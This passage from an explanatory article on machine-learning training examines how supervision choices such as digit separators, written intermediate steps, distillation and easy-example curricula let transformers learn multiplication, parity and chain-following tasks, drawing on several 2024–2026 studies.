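With both changes and longer training examples, the network was at least 99% accurate on products of two numbers with up to 12 digits, and 84% accurate at 15 digits. So a 12-layer transformer trained only on answers can learn to multiply, although Bai's didn't. Bai and colleagues already wrote the digits backwards and used numbers of equal length, so neither format change explains why the results differ. The difference could come from Shen and colleagues' larger network, the many short products they mixed in, or their longer training, which covered about 90 million examples, counting repeats, against about 5 million in Bai's longest two-layer runs.

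Adding spaces between digits can help training. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of two four-digit numbers. With a space token between neighbouring digits, it reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy from three random starts. Without the spaces it reached 1%, though from only one start. The network again learned the middle digits last, and without spaces it never learned them.

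Satariyan and colleagues found that the network uses the space before each answer digit to hold the carry into that digit's column. In one test, they ran the network on a product whose carry into column 3 was 10, but replaced its internal state at the space before that column's digit with the state from a product whose carry was 5. The answer digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. They suggest that spaces help because the network must both represent the current digit and predict the next one at a digit's position, but only predict the next digit at a space. They have not tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that extra positions allow.

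### How current models multiply

All these results concern answers given without written working. Writing it out makes the task much easier. When the network that Satariyan and colleagues trained could do this, it got every product right after 13,000 training steps.

The steps have to be small enough, though. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that learned to split a product into parts and still scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. For $983\times43$, one model correctly found 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to add them all in a single step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

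Small language models are unreliable at multiplication when they have to answer at once. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems of up to three by four digits, with room for only a short answer. Accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models from several companies, including the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy often fell to nearly zero on problems harder than multiplying two five-digit numbers with no zeros.

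The strongest models do far better. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), a developer's informal test, asks each model for seven products, five times each, the largest multiplying two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had passed the nine-digit product in May 2025, but that test compared answers with a rounded value, so it could have marked a correct answer wrong. Deng, a co-author of Bai's paper, told AIhub in an earlier interview that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication and its successor o1 with more than nine digits.

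The perfect scores don't show that these models can multiply without intermediate steps. The test's author doesn't state whether the models could use tools, and Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use them for larger calculations. Tool use hardly matters to a user, but it matters for the study of training because a model that calls a calculator hasn't learned how to carry digits.

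### Parity in small steps

Intermediate steps also rescue long parities. Take a parity of 50 inputs chosen from 100, and suppose each training example gives not only the final label but also the running products

$$p_1=x_{i_1},\qquad p_2=p_1x_{i_2},\qquad p_3=p_2x_{i_3},\ \ldots$$

where $i_1,i_2,\ldots$ are the positions of the relevant inputs. At each step the learner already has the previous product and only has to find one more input, out of at most 100. The whole task takes at most 5,000 such tests. Kearns's bound doesn't apply, because it covers learners that receive only the final label.

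Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer learning the parity of $k$ inputs. Without the intermediate products, any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many steps. When the loss includes those products, the transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update, provided the trainer supplies the correct earlier products at each step of the computation. If the model has to rely on its own earlier products, it can still learn efficiently from extra data that lets it check them. The result builds on *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), which studied recurrent networks.

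*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies the parity of all the inputs rather than a chosen subset. Its guarantee on the final error is much stronger with written steps than without them. The weak guarantee without steps doesn't prove that learning fails, since it only limits how large the error can be.

These theorems show how much the training signal matters, but the signal they use reveals which inputs are relevant. Multiplying two consecutive running products leaves one input; for example, $p_1p_2=x_{i_2}$. Anyone who can write out the steps already knows which inputs matter and could set the weights by hand. The results are more useful for tasks where people can show their working on examples but can't state the rule they are following.

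### Copying a better network

Training on the better model's outputs is sometimes enough, without information about its steps. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained deep networks to recognise speech sounds, then trained networks with one hidden layer to reproduce the deep networks' output scores. These shallow networks became about as accurate as some of the deeper ones, and more accurate than shallow networks trained on the original labels. Researchers now call this method distillation.

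The experiment is good evidence that training had missed a more accurate model. The shallow architecture could already express that model, and gradient descent reached it when the targets changed. So at least part of the apparent advantage of depth in that task came from easier training rather than from functions that only deep networks can express.

Scores probably make better training targets than labels because they contain more information. A label might record only that a sound is a "b", while the deep network's scores also record that it is close to a "d" and nothing like an "s". The shallow network can therefore learn about several sounds from each example.

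Training a network to copy a better network's outputs doesn't always work. Most of Safran and Shamir's 20-unit students got stuck even though they were copying a teacher's exact outputs. A parity label is also the complete output of a small network that computes parity, yet it gives gradient descent almost no useful signal. Distillation helps when the better network's outputs contain information that the original labels leave out.

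### Easy examples

The mix of examples is part of the training procedure too. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained transformers to multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. They tried adding layers, writing the answers backwards, and using a larger share of easy products, in which the second number has only one nonzero digit.

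| Changes to a one-layer network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Easy examples | 0.0 |
| More layers | 1.6 |
| More layers, reversed answers | 8.7 |
| More layers, easy examples | 64.9 |
| All three | 99.9 |

The last network needed more layers, so the improvement came partly from a larger class. But adding layers alone helped very little, and the easy examples made the largest difference once the network was deep enough. Qiu and colleagues also found that a network trained only on hard products did badly on easy ones, which suggests that it hadn't learned even the basic rules. Too many easy examples also hurt performance.

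In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that easy examples can be essential when a model learns by reinforcement learning on final answers. In their task, the input names a starting point and lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains with $n$ points each. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting point, and 0 otherwise. It gets no reward or correction for the steps in between.

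A one-layer transformer can solve this task by following the links one at a time. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for every length in one step. A model could also solve it inefficiently by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it reaches the end.

Two theorems describe what training does:

- If a fixed share $c$ of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end, training learns to follow the links. The probability of a correct step reaches $1-\varepsilon$ after a time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, and this holds for starting points at any distance.
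- If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

Suppose a model must follow a chain of links to the correct one of two ends, and gets a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. At each step it follows the correct link 80% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From two steps away, it follows both links with probability $0.8^2=0.64$, so its average reward is $0.64+0.36/2=0.82$. From 50 steps away, the probability of no jump is about 0.000014, and the average reward is barely above one half. If training raises the 80% to 81%, the average reward rises by about 0.008 on the short problem and by about 0.000006 on the long one. Training on long problems alone therefore gives almost no gradient. Adding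 examples that start near the end of a chain teaches the model to follow a single link, and it can solve the long problems by repeating that step.

The theorems cover a one-layer transformer without the usual non-linear attention, in which training changes only one of the two weight matrices. The model must also start with a slight preference for moving forwards, as if from earlier training. The positive theorem assumes that examples are either easy or very hard, but experiments also succeeded with medium ones.

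Ran-Milo and colleagues then tried the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, using systems of equations in which finding one variable requires finding others first. They gave all three versions in the table the same test, on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9 |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6 |

Training without any problems of the test difficulty worked much better than training only on problems of that difficulty. Training only on very easy problems also failed to prepare the model for the hard ones. The 52.9% is a milder failure than the one in the theorem, where training makes no progress, unless the model could already solve about half of these problems before training.

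Sometimes the data lacks hard examples rather than easy ones. Zarechnev's small adders needed more of the hardest sums. In both cases, the original data gave training too little signal about something the solution required.

### What people must already know

All the successful changes seem to make the training signal reflect partial progress. The original signal in these tasks stays almost flat until the model gets nearly everything right. With the changes, a running sum that is off by 3 has a lower loss than one that is off by 30, and a model that can follow two links has a lower loss on a short chain. In a parity task, each running product identifies one input.

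The changes differ in how much of the solution someone has to know beforehand.

| Change | What people must know |
|---|---|
| Training on every step of a rule (Wei) | The whole algorithm |
| Running products for a parity | Which inputs count |
| Written steps, later removed | A worked solution for each training problem |
| A loss on the running sum | One useful intermediate quantity, with its value for each problem |
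| Padding and reversing numbers | How the columns line up and which way carries travel |
| Copying another network | No rule, but a better network must already exist |
| Adding easy examples | Which problems need fewer steps |

Most of the multiplication studies depend on an algorithm known for centuries. Bai and colleagues identified the running sum as the right quantity to supervise partly by studying a network that had already succeeded, and they note that this loss suits only this task. Combining methods can help, as in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), where written steps worked best together with position labels that match up related digits. Without the steps, no model learned to multiply reliably.

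Nobody can write down the correct intermediate quantities for recognising a photograph or judging an essay. That leaves the two methods at the bottom of the table. Training a new network to copy a better one requires obtaining the better one first, and sorting problems by difficulty requires a guess about what makes them difficult for a network.
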